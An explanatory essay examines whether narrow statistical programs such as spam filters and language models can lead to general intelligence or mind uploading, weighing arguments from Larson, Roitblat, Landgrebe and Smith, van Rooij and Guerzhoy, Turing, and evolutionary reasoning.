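# Whether narrow statistical programs can lead to general intelligence and mind uploading

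## What the dispute is about

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that does one task, or a few related tasks, and that people must rebuild or retrain before it can do anything else. Spam filters and chess engines are examples. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be a machine that could learn and do about as wide a range of tasks as a human can, including ones nobody prepared it for. Mind uploading is the more speculative aim of preserving a particular person's mind by running their brain as a program. Researchers and philosophers have argued for decades over whether work on narrow software brings either closer.

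Critics claim that narrow statistical programs do not lead to general intelligence or mind uploading. They hold that today's software only multiplies and adds stored values, and that no number of successes at set tasks amounts to a mind or to part of one, because the difference is one of kind. *Isn't It Time for an Artificial Intelligence Reality Check?* (2021), a Mind Matters column about a book by the computer scientist Erik Larson, criticizes futurists for assuming a bridge from narrow applications to general intelligence when "no such bridge exists". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the field persistently makes the mistake of believing that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. Boris Kriuk argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) that making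 models bigger yields only "broader narrow intelligence".

The usual reply is that brains are made of ordinary matter and produce general intelligence, so a machine could in principle produce it too. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, supports this by pointing out that phenomena that once seemed ineffable, such as the movement of living bodies, turned out to be continuous with everyday physics. Many people who accept the reply add that programs can reach general intelligence gradually. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Ben Goertzel (2023) reports, but does not share, the view among deep neural network enthusiasts that improving current systems will get there "step by step". But even if a machine with general intelligence is possible, it does not follow that any present program is a step towards it.

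### What it means to follow numbers

A very small spam filter shows what the critics are describing. It counts two words in each email and computes a score:

score = 2.1 × (count of "free") − 1.3 × (count of "meeting") − 0.5

The filter's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it does, are 2.1, −1.3 and −0.5. An email that contains "free" once and "meeting" not at all scores 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns any score into a probability, which is about 0.83 for a score of 1.6. Adding one "meeting" to the same email lowers the score to 0.3 and the probability to about 0.57.

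Nobody has to pick these weights by hand, because training sets them. Suppose a person has marked the first email as not spam. The correct output was 0, the filter gave 0.83, and so the error is 0.83. The training rule moves each weight against the error, in proportion to the count which that weight multiplies and to a small constant, the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1:

new weight for "free" = 2.1 − 0.1 × 0.83 × 1 ≈ 2.02

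The weight for "meeting" doesn't change, since the word did not occur, and the constant falls from −0.5 to about −0.58. The same email now gets a spam probability of about 0.81. That is a tiny change, but repeating the process with thousands of marked emails brings the weights to values that sort mail fairly well. The programmer never writes down what spam is. No amount of this training will enable the filter to translate French, because it takes in two counts and gives out one probability, whatever its weights.

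A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses the same kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes such models as neural networks that developers typically train on large collections of text to predict how a sequence continues. The program turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers of weights, and ends with a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A version of the filter's formula that handles many options converts those scores into probabilities. During training, the correct answer is the token that came next in the text, and the rule shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. The filter has three weights, while a model that Kriuk uses as an example has 70 billion. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says a typical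 large model is trained on about 20 trillion tokens of text, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

The filter and a language model differ in more than size. In the filter, "free" adds 2.1 to the score no matter what surrounds it. A language model applies other functions between its layers, so a word's effect depends on its neighbours. Developers also usually train the model further to answer questions, reason and act, though it still works by arithmetic on stored numbers.

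Following numbers and being narrow are therefore separate properties. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had both. It scored positions by adding up weighted features, searched for the moves with the best scores, and could only play chess. Current language models also follow numbers, but they are not confined to one task. Kriuk, who is skeptical that scale is enough, grants that a single model can write poetry, summarise law, explain thermodynamics and debug code. A critic thus cannot infer that a program is narrow from its arithmetic alone. It is equally wrong to infer that a spam filter is an early stage of a general mind because its training rule resembles a language model's.

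The complaint about numbers, in its strongest form, would rule out every program on a digital computer, including brain emulations. Some critics accept that. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for one side of a debate book, responds that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition can't be computed. No such argument is as generally accepted as the halting problem proof, which shows that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. The lack of such an argument leaves AGI an open possibility but doesn't indicate how far off it is.

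### Narrow and general

Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, defines its opposite, a narrow program, as one whose intelligence is tied to a specific set of tasks. It cannot apply what it has learned to very different contexts or reinterpret its task in light of the wider world. If the task changes slightly, a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure it.

Deep Blue easily fits the description of a narrow program, but language models fit it badly. Goertzel (2023) prefers to call them "closed-scope", because their range is wider than any one person's but limited to the tasks exemplified on the internet. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists among recent achievements of AI a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That proof was not on the internet in 2023. Proving theorems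 is an old kind of task, but this theorem was new, so whether the proof lies outside the closed scope depends on whether one counts kinds of task or individual problems. Much of the dispute over whether language models are narrow depends on the same choice.

Definitions of general intelligence fall into three main families, and they do not always give the same verdict.

One family of definitions is based on performance across tasks. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They draw on Legg and Hutter's formal measure, which averages performance over all computable tasks. On this view, intelligence is a continuum, and AGI is a region of it without a sharp boundary.

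One definition of general intelligence is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, trace it to the AI researcher François Chollet, who objected that developers can raise a system's performance with enough data or narrow tuning. He built the ARC-AGI puzzles to test instead how little preparation a system needs before it can do something unfamiliar.

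The remaining group of definitions is based on economic value. Fletcher and Khan quote OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work"; *From Grind to Grasp* requires this for *all* economically valuable cognitive work. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, would count an AI as "transformative" once it could get hired, without being recognised as an AI, for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Leaked documents put the threshold agreed between Microsoft and OpenAI at $100 billion in profits, which depends on commercial success as much as on intelligence.

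Two people can agree on every fact about a program and still disagree about whether it is general, because one is asking about the range of tasks it can do and the other about how well it learns new ones. A bright ten-year-old learns a new game in minutes but would be a poor tax adviser, while a program trained on the records of every profession might do most paid work and still be slow to master a new profession. "Human level" is also ambiguous. Fletcher and Khan point out that it could mean the level of the best human at each task, an average one, or one drawn at random. They also report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some models have already reached a kind of AGI, on the grounds that Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers. Coding is one domain, and Fletcher and Khan read parity in a single domain as evidence of specialised skill.

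The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, would drop the question because he finds the concept of general intelligence meaningless. If he is right, one can still ask whether a program will learn to drive or run a laboratory, but there is no fact about whether it has become general. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* treats generality as a matter of degree and argues that the models have much less of it than the hype suggests. People who do use the term agree that it involves the ability to learn and do a wide range of tasks, including tasks the system was not prepared for.

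### Four senses of "path"

"Leads to" is as slippery as "general". A narrow program might be a path to general intelligence in at least four senses.

The boldest claim is that scaling up the same statistical method will produce general intelligence. Its best-known statement is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", which *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises as the view that computation has driven progress more reliably than hand-built assumptions. That paper accepts that the method has kept improving but disputes that this shows it will reach general intelligence. It argues that benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems used to compare systems, do not test for all the structural requirements of general intelligence, so a system's scores can keep rising without it meeting those requirements.

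LeCun also rejects making models larger as a route to general intelligence, at least for models trained on text. IT之家 reports his estimate that a child awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four has received about 100 terabytes through the optic nerve, roughly as much as the largest models get from nearly all public text. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun considers language models useful but no route to real intelligence, and his company AMI is building "world models" of the physical world instead. Those would also be number-following programs. He objects to what the programs train on and predict, not to their use of numbers. Genewein and colleagues, who work at a company with good reason to be optimistic, say it is unclear whether today's approach suffices for AGI or can be extended to reach it.

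A narrow program can also be a source of ideas and hardware. In Mitchell's own history of the field, deep neural networks had existed since the 1970s but took off around 2010, when huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods became available together. They then powered speech recognition, image recognition, game playing and protein folding. Most of these programs were narrow, but language models use the same family of techniques and the same kind of chips. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, has fallen about threefold a year, largely through many small changes. This kind of progress doesn't require a continuum between narrow programs and general intelligence, since a program may contribute one training technique and then be discarded.

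A narrow program might also become a component of a larger system. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) proposes an "archipelago of experts", arguing that if human intelligence is mostly brittle, specialised expertise, then a system of millions of specialised modules should count as general too. Goertzel thinks that incrementally improving language models is not a viable way to reach human-level AGI, but that they could form a significant part of such a system. Small systems of this kind are already common. *From Grind to Grasp* describes a controller program that gets an answer from a language model, checks it against tests, and either returns it or tries again.

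Lastly, a program can be a research tool, as a microscope can help researchers find a vaccine without being part of it. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for production chips. AI training relies on both matrix multiplication and chips.

Critics mostly have enlargement in mind, as do the people whose slogans they attack. In Mitchell's examples, commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution and later called the language model GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence. Defenders of language models usually mean enlargement too. Defenders of older narrow programs tend to fall back on the claim that those programs contributed ideas and hardware, since hardly anyone thinks a bigger Deep Blue would have started to converse. Landgrebe and Smith reject all four senses because they think general machine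 intelligence is impossible. In much of the argument, the two sides are using different senses. Chess programs could have contributed chips or techniques without growing into minds, and such contributions are no evidence that enlargement works.

### Why uploading is a different question

A brain emulation is a program that reproduces how a particular brain works, based on measurements of it. Mind uploading means emulating a person's brain with the aim that their mind survives in the program. It requires measuring the brain in enough detail, starting with a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections, which is costly to make even for small animals. It also requires a model of how those neurons behave and a computer that can run it. Testing the emulation's performance cannot settle whether it is conscious, or whether it is the same person or a copy.

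None of these requirements appears in any definition of AGI above. Developers can train a language model without measuring a brain. A faithful emulation of a person would be generally intelligent because the person was, even if its builders had no idea how intelligence works. Uploading would therefore show that a machine can have general intelligence, but achieving AGI would leave open whether uploading is possible. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that even systems far beyond human level might not be able to upload human brains.

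General intelligence and uploading also rest on different assumptions. Mitchell calls uploading an extreme corollary of the information-processing model of mind, which holds that thinking happens wholly in the brain and can in theory be separated from the body. Someone who doubts this about human minds could still expect machines with some other design to reach general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith reject both prospects on the same premise. Simon (2023), reviewing their first edition, describes it as the claim that AI systems cannot adequately model complex dynamical systems such as the brain. This premise applies directly to uploading, because an emulation is a model of a brain. It rules out AGI only if a machine must model the system that produces human intelligence in order to match that intelligence.

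For uploading, too, the answer depends on what "path" means. Enlarging a language model does not show how a particular person's neurons connect. Narrow programs matter to uploading mainly as tools. Software that traces neurons through stacks of microscope images does one task and will never become a mind, but without it, mapping any sizeable brain would take more human labour than anyone could pay for.

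## The argument that the gap is one of kind

A list of things today's programs cannot do is weak evidence of a difference in kind, because later programs may do them. Critics need a reason to expect the failures to last even as the programs improve. They have offered several, from a complaint about a careless inference to a mathematical proof.

### First steps and last steps

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that optimism about AI rested on a "first step fallacy". Dreyfus (2012) explains in *A History of First Step Fallacies* that calling an early success a first step already assumes that the last step will succeed. Mitchell reports that Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

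According to this argument, success at one task counts as progress towards general intelligence only if the two lie on a continuum. Nobody has shown that they do, so the success is no evidence of progress. Mitchell applies this reasoning to the announcements about Deep Blue and GPT-3, and to IBM's description of Watson, its quiz-playing program, as "a first step into cognitive systems".

She treats the three together, though they are different cases. Deep Blue could only search chess positions. Watson's engineers had turned the quiz show *Jeopardy!* into a fixed routine of parsing a clue, interpreting it and retrieving an answer. GPT-3 could attempt a task it hadn't been specifically trained for if the user put a few examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations and then a fourth word without one. This is called few-shot learning, and it doesn't change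 the model's weights. GPT-3 was much less narrow than Deep Blue because it often needed only a new prompt to attempt a new task, where a narrow program would need reprogramming.

A 2021 forum post, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, agrees that people overrate first steps but holds that even chess methods carried over to other problems that a program can solve by searching a tree of moves. It says this is how DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo, its Go program, to MuZero, which also plays Atari games. The post guesses that chess amounts to 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 to 1%, which puts GPT-3 a factor of 1,000 above chess and a factor of 100 below the goal. The percentages are invented, as the post more or less admits, and placing all three on one scale assumes the continuum that Mitchell denies. The point about methods is sounder, though Mitchell could accept it without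 conceding a continuum.

Bar-Hillel was right that early success does not guarantee reaching the goal, but the goal may still be reachable. A monkey up a tree and an engineer's small test rocket may both be ten metres nearer the moon, and their height doesn't show that only the rocket's method can be extended. Dreyfus goes further when he says there is no reason to think AI is even possible. To support that claim he needed to identify a specific obstacle, and according to Mitchell he thought it was common sense. The expert systems of the 1980s support his view for one type of program. Human experts wrote down their rules but left out the background knowledge they used without noticing, and the programs broke down in unfamiliar situations. Language models pick up background knowledge from text, so the failure of expert systems doesn't show that language models will fail too.

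Dreyfus also discusses uploading. He writes that hard-headed materialists long to become information, much as Google digitises old books, and suggests that they face up to their mortality instead. Because this is advice about what to want, it has no bearing on whether uploading would work.

### Inference to an explanation

Erik Larson does name an obstacle, which is abduction, or reasoning from a fact to something that would explain it. Deduction draws out what already follows from the premises, and induction generalises from cases. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a minister resigned the day after secret recordings surfaced will suppose that the recordings were damaging, even if the article doesn't say so. The reader does this without being given a list of explanations to choose from.

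In his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson argued that general intelligence needs abduction, that machine learning performs only induction, and that no known algorithm supplies abduction in general. He concluded that success at narrow tasks, which need only induction, does not bring general intelligence closer. His examples of what nobody knew how to engineer included reading a newspaper and holding a basic conversation.

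Those examples are less convincing now. Larson himself, in *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (2025), an article for Mind Matters, grants that language models can simulate conversation across many topics. Newspaper reading is a little harder to judge. Mitchell noted in 2021 that the best programs already outscored people on reading-comprehension benchmarks, and warned that they could do this by using statistical cues that happen to match the right answer. But a current model can't rely on the quirks of a fixed test when a user asks about this morning's paper and improvises follow-up questions. It will usually still explain why the minister resigned, and suggest other explanations if asked.

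Larson answers that the models are still "induction engines" and that their invented facts and brittle reasoning show it. This keeps his description of the models but undermines his original argument. If an induction engine can read a newspaper and converse, then either those tasks do not need a separate algorithm for abduction or the models have some capacity for it. Larson could still say that he chose poor examples and that real abduction shows only in explanations nobody has thought of before, as in science. That version can be tested, but it gives up the claim that such models cannot handle ordinary reading and conversation.

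The premise that no algorithm for abduction exists also needs qualifying. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, cites work on abductive logic going back to 1993. Programs in that tradition typically choose among explanations built from knowledge that people have supplied, so they don't refute Larson, whose point is about where new hypotheses come from. But they do show that machines can perform some kinds of abduction.

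Larson's 2025 article adds a second argument. Engineers must first represent a problem in a form that a computer can handle, then specify a finite series of steps for it to carry out. Larson says this already narrows the problem. His argument holds for a chess program, which can represent only chess. But a language model represents problems as text, and people can put nearly any problem into text. Its steps are fixed too, but that needn't limit it to a fixed range of tasks, since an ordinary computer has a fixed set of instructions and can run any program. Larson also took the disappointment over GPT-5 in 2025 as a sign that making models bigger had stopped producing worthwhile gains, but models have improved a great deal since then.

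### Problems that nobody has structured

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, looks for the barrier in the kind of problem to be solved. He uses Herbert Simon's idea of a well-structured problem, which has a definite test for a solution, a known set of possible states and a known set of moves between them, as chess does. An ill-structured problem lacks some or all of these, and much of the work of solving it is deciding what the problem is. For example, protecting Venice from the sea could mean building flood barriers, raising the city or cutting carbon emissions, and no test will show afterwards whether the choice was right.

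Roitblat argues that a general intelligence must handle both well-structured and ill-structured problems from start to finish, while machine learning solves only well-structured ones, after people have structured them. He lists 17 human contributions to a language model's success, including the training data, the number of layers, the training task, the feedback and the prompt, and only one by the machine, the adjustment of its weights. As an example he gives a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues, which compared doctors using a language model with the model working alone. The model alone made better diagnoses, which Roitblat attributes to the researchers, who had spent considerable time refining its prompt.

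He is right that people do more of the work than many reports of AI success admit. But his list doesn't distinguish building a problem-solver from solving a problem. Children don't choose how many neurons they have or what language they hear, yet we credit them with the solutions they find as adults. Even a good consultant does better when someone presents the case well. Training is a well-structured problem, with a definite error to reduce and a definite way to change the weights, but it doesn't follow that the trained program can cope only with well-structured problems. Natural selection also works by a simple rule, and it produced people, who can handle problems that aren't well structured.

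Solving an insight problem requires seeing it in a new way. Roitblat says that current models can repeat solutions to such problems when people have published them, but could not find one for a problem with no known answer. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners, both red, are removed. A computer could try every arrangement, though even the full board has more than 12 million. The insight is that each domino covers one red and one black square, so 31 dominoes need 31 of each. The cut board has 30 red and 32 black squares, so the dominoes cannot cover it.

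That prediction has failed, at least for mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof and the faster ways to multiply matrices that Genewein and colleagues list were new. A critic could answer that the programs found them by trying many possibilities very quickly. But Roitblat warns that nobody can infer a method from the fact of a solution, so these results show neither that the programs had insight nor that they lacked it.

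His wider claim about ill-structured problems holds up better against this. A theorem comes with a definite test, and people usually chose which theorem to attempt. Performance in real work would show how far AI systems can frame vague problems for themselves. Roitblat does not rule out general intelligence in machines, but he thinks it will take inventions that nobody has made yet. The gap he describes is therefore between present methods and general intelligence, which is smaller than the gap between machines and minds.

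### Modelling a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith do argue for impossibility. Rapaport reconstructs their case, which comes down to this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
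5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean one whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and which loses information when averaged over time and space. Their main example is conversation. What a person says next may depend on a remark from years ago and on what she is trying to achieve at that moment, so they conclude that there is no stable distribution from which to draw adequate training data.

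Rapaport objects to nearly every step of the argument. His reply to the second premise matters most for AGI. He distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same results by any procedure, from emulating it, which means following the same internal procedure. For example, two programs may both sort a list correctly by different procedures. He thinks AGI needs only simulation, and that it need not simulate any particular person, because human intelligence covers a range and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it.

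The fourth premise is too strong for the evidence. Landgrebe and Smith show that complex systems do not fit any *known* type of mathematical model, but Rapaport points out that they might fit an unknown type. He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. If that is the definition, calling the brain complex assumes what they set out to prove. Thurner and colleagues, the specialists Landgrebe and Smith cite, say that complex systems are algorithmic.

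Landgrebe and Smith also differ from Rapaport on what counts as "well enough". They hold that a machine that takes over complex human tasks needs exact predictions, and they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which human drivers are not. Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Language models fit his view, since they learned to converse, imperfectly but usefully, from the kind of data that Landgrebe and Smith considered inadequate.

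Uploading is a harder case because an upload has to emulate a brain. Even so, requiring it to predict the brain's behavior exactly seems too strict. A weather program cannot forecast next month's storms, but its simulated storms form and move much as real ones do. Similarly, an emulation might choose a different lunch from the original person and still have that person's memories and character. It is not known how accurate an emulation would need to be, or whether an approximate copy would preserve the person. Landgrebe and Smith's argument gives a reason to worry about both questions but does not settle them.

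### A proof about learning from behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant much more to the other side. They accept for the sake of argument that cognition is computation, so that some program could in principle behave like a human. They then set out to prove that nobody can feasibly find such a program by learning from data.

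They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw error-free samples of human behaviour and use any learning method, present or future. Each sample pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, with something a human might do in it. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s is humanlike in situation *s*. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

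Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something humanlike in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is what blind guessing would achieve, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them humanlike, and *n* is 100, a margin of 1/*n* means the program is right 51% of the time. The engineer doesn't have to succeed reliably either, since the probability of finding such a program may also be small, subject to the same kind of limit on how fast it shrinks. The requirement is deliberately weak, because if nobody can feasibly meet it, nobody can feasibly build anything more humanlike.

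"Feasibly" here means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. A problem is tractable if some method solves every case of it within such a time, and intractable otherwise. Large cases of an intractable problem can take astronomical amounts of time.

The proof works by way of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of *n* bits and y is a single bit, along with a size limit *k* and a promise. Either some efficient program within the limit predicts y from x perfectly, or no program within the limit is right with a probability above

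1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c))

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. For *n* = 100 and *c* = 1/2 this is about 50.1%. The solver has to say which of the two is true. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, given standard assumptions. van Rooij and colleagues use his result as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
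2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and *k* as the size limit.
3. Run M many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly produce at least one program that clearly beats chance. (If M succeeds once in a hundred runs on average, the probability that 500 runs all fail is about 0.7%.) If no program beats chance, none of M's will.
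5. The best score therefore reveals which case holds, and M has given a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance.

Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so no such M can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however human it seems. They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning, which they consider as open-ended as the whole mind. They also think building the capacities one at a time would not help, because a feasible way to make and join the parts would be a feasible way to make the whole.

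Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw at the step where M receives samples from Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof assumes that M can learn *human behaviour*, but Perfect-vs-Chance can supply samples from any source that a fast program can imitate. Some of these sources are unlike anything a human has ever done, and M may fail on them. Requiring M to learn from every such source makes the proof valid, but it then shows only that no method can learn everything, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

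Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels on the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although programs learned to do it in 2012. It would also show that no program can feasibly learn to tell dark images from bright ones. A family of problems can be intractable even if many of its members are easy, and the theorem does not establish whether human behaviour is one of the easy ones.

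There are reasons to think that human behaviour is relatively easy to learn, because it has a great deal of structure. People's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. A source that cannot be learned looks more like a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input until the output shows no usable pattern. A defender of the theorem might answer that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including scrambling ones, and van Rooij and colleagues do think that people with these tools can in principle compute anything computable. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easy if the data include what people write on the paper, and that the task becomes artificial if they don't. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, so failing to do so doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

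A repaired proof would also need an exact definition of "humanlike", which nobody has, and would have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first mastered ImageNet had a bias that suited images. Children come to behave like humans after a limited number of experiences, so the task is feasible for a learner with the right starting point, which evolution gave them. Whether engineers can find one that works as well is an open question, and the theorem doesn't help answer it.

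The objection succeeds. The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues is valid, but it applies to a different problem. The objection doesn't prove the opposite of their claim, however. Guerzhoy says he has not proved human behaviour learnable, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. That same year, van Rooij and Guest repeated the intractability claim in an article for psychologists, which Radboud University announced.

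Complexity theory can bear on the practical limits of AI. Modern encryption depends on particular problems staying infeasible at practical sizes, and a result of that type about human behaviour would be very serious news for AI developers. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities because its results mainly describe fully general solutions.

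The theorem would be a less serious obstacle to uploading, because it is about learning from behaviour. Dr. Ingenia sees only what people do and has to find a program that does the same, whereas the builders of an emulation would start from the brain itself. Building an emulation may also be beyond anyone's ability, but the theorem would not be the reason.

### What argument can settle without experiments

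*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts objections to language models by the limit they allege. A critic may say that no computer could produce human-level language, that producing it would take impossibly long, that a model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data, that a model has no room to represent what it would need, or that language is not a computational process. Many objections turn out to be about learning from data, even when they sound more absolute. One example is LeCun's complaint that language models lack a model of the world. Large enough networks can represent such a model, so he must mean that they will not learn it from text.

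Pure argument works well for some of these purposes and badly for others. A proof could show that a task is uncomputable, as the halting problem is. But what a program can learn from a body of data depends on the data, the program and the world that produced them, and a critic who leaves these out has not yet shown anything about language models. Guerzhoy finds that even the objections he can state precisely are far from proven, usually because cognitive science is not developed enough to define the target or because the mathematics covers only the worst cases.

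Guerzhoy also challenges the view that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced us. Either that was an exponentially unlikely accident, or the problem is easier than it seems, perhaps because P = NP. This would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Few theorists believe that P = NP, but Guerzhoy would sooner doubt them than believe in the accident. His argument has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, because Dr. Ingenia has to match a target fixed in advance, while evolution did not.

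The philosopher John Searle famously argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. His claim does not imply that machines will fail at any particular task, so no experiment on their behaviour could refute it. An employer deciding whether to use an AI system could ignore the claim, but it matters to someone deciding whether to be uploaded, because if Searle is right, the upload might talk and act exactly as she does and have no mind.

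## The argument that general intelligence can be reached by degrees

Critics who say that the gap is one of kind have to allow for the fact that brains crossed it. The reply that intelligence is not magic starts there. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The brain consists of ordinary matter, and general intelligence is something that this matter does.
2. Evolution produced the human brain by altering the brains of earlier animals a little at a time.
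3. None of the alterations added a non-physical ingredient.
4. Therefore ordinary matter can come to have general intelligence through small changes.

Someone who believes in an immaterial soul will reject the first premise or the third, but most other people will find the conclusion hard to avoid. There is also some evidence that much of the change was simply growth. Scott Alexander's blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) cites research by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and others suggesting that a species' skill across a wide range of mental tasks depends fairly directly on how many neurons it has.

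Humans also have abilities that evolution never selected for. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, yet people now fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales in machines they designed. Selection on a limited set of problems can therefore produce an ability that applies far beyond them, which is roughly what AI developers hope to get from training. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, adds that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limit, because they had to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy, and skill at algebraic number theory had no survival value.

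The argument shows only that some gradual path to general intelligence exists, not that present software is on it. Evolution improved millions of species by small changes, and nearly all of those lineages developed other traits instead, such as better wings or a keener sense of smell. Stuart Dreyfus's example of the tree-climbing monkey poses a problem for both sides. Climbing brought no animal closer to the moon, but some tree-dwelling primates had descendants who went there, through changes that had little to do with climbing.

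The argument gives less support to uploading than to general intelligence, which has a natural precedent. No natural process has ever moved a person's mind into a second brain. If the first premise is true, a perfect physical duplicate of a brain would lack nothing that the original has. But a program is not a physical duplicate, and the premises leave open whether running one would produce the same mind.

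### Turing's child machine

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce human intelligence, but the mathematician Alan Turing thought that engineers could do it faster. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) is famous for replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Near the end, Turing suggests that to build a machine that does well at the game, engineers could write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, rather than simulate an adult's mind directly. He compares the child's brain to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hopes there is so little mechanism that it would be easy to program.

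Turing had worked towards this idea for some years. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, he described intelligence as learning from experience in a 1947 lecture, and in a 1948 report he discussed educating networks of simple units by rewards and punishments. In the 1950 paper he also drew a parallel with evolution, in which the machine's initial structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He answered the worry that a machine without eyes or legs could not go to school by citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and whose education shows that two-way communication of some kind is enough.

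Turing correctly predicted that learning would take machines further than hand-written rules, as the decline of expert systems shows, but he underestimated how much teaching they would need. As a first approximation, he assumed that a machine would need about as much as a human child. A language model that trains on 20 trillion tokens gets vastly more. At 20,000 words a day, a person would need about two million years to hear that much. Perhaps a child's brain starts with a good deal already built in, or perhaps the training rule is a poor way of learning. Either way, today's machines learned to converse differently from how Turing expected.

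### Why good prediction might require general ability

A language model's basic training rewards only predicting the next token, so defenders of this argument need a reason to expect general ability to result. They usually argue that text records the results of nearly everything people do with their minds, and that beyond a certain point a program cannot predict those results without doing something similar itself.

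The If Anyone Builds It page gives the example of Alice, who is new in town and memorises each route she needs, and Beth, who learns the map. A town with 100 places has 4,950 pairs of places, and one map with a few hundred streets covers them all. A learner with limited memory and enough journeys to make is better off with the map. Much the same is true of text that contains a multiplication of two six-digit numbers. There are more than 400 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, and the answers would not fit into Kriuk's 70 billion weights. A model that got nearly all of them right would have to contain something like a method of multiplying.

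Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, builds on this idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He says that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also calls the predictor a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program that predicts a text well needs to store only what it failed to predict.

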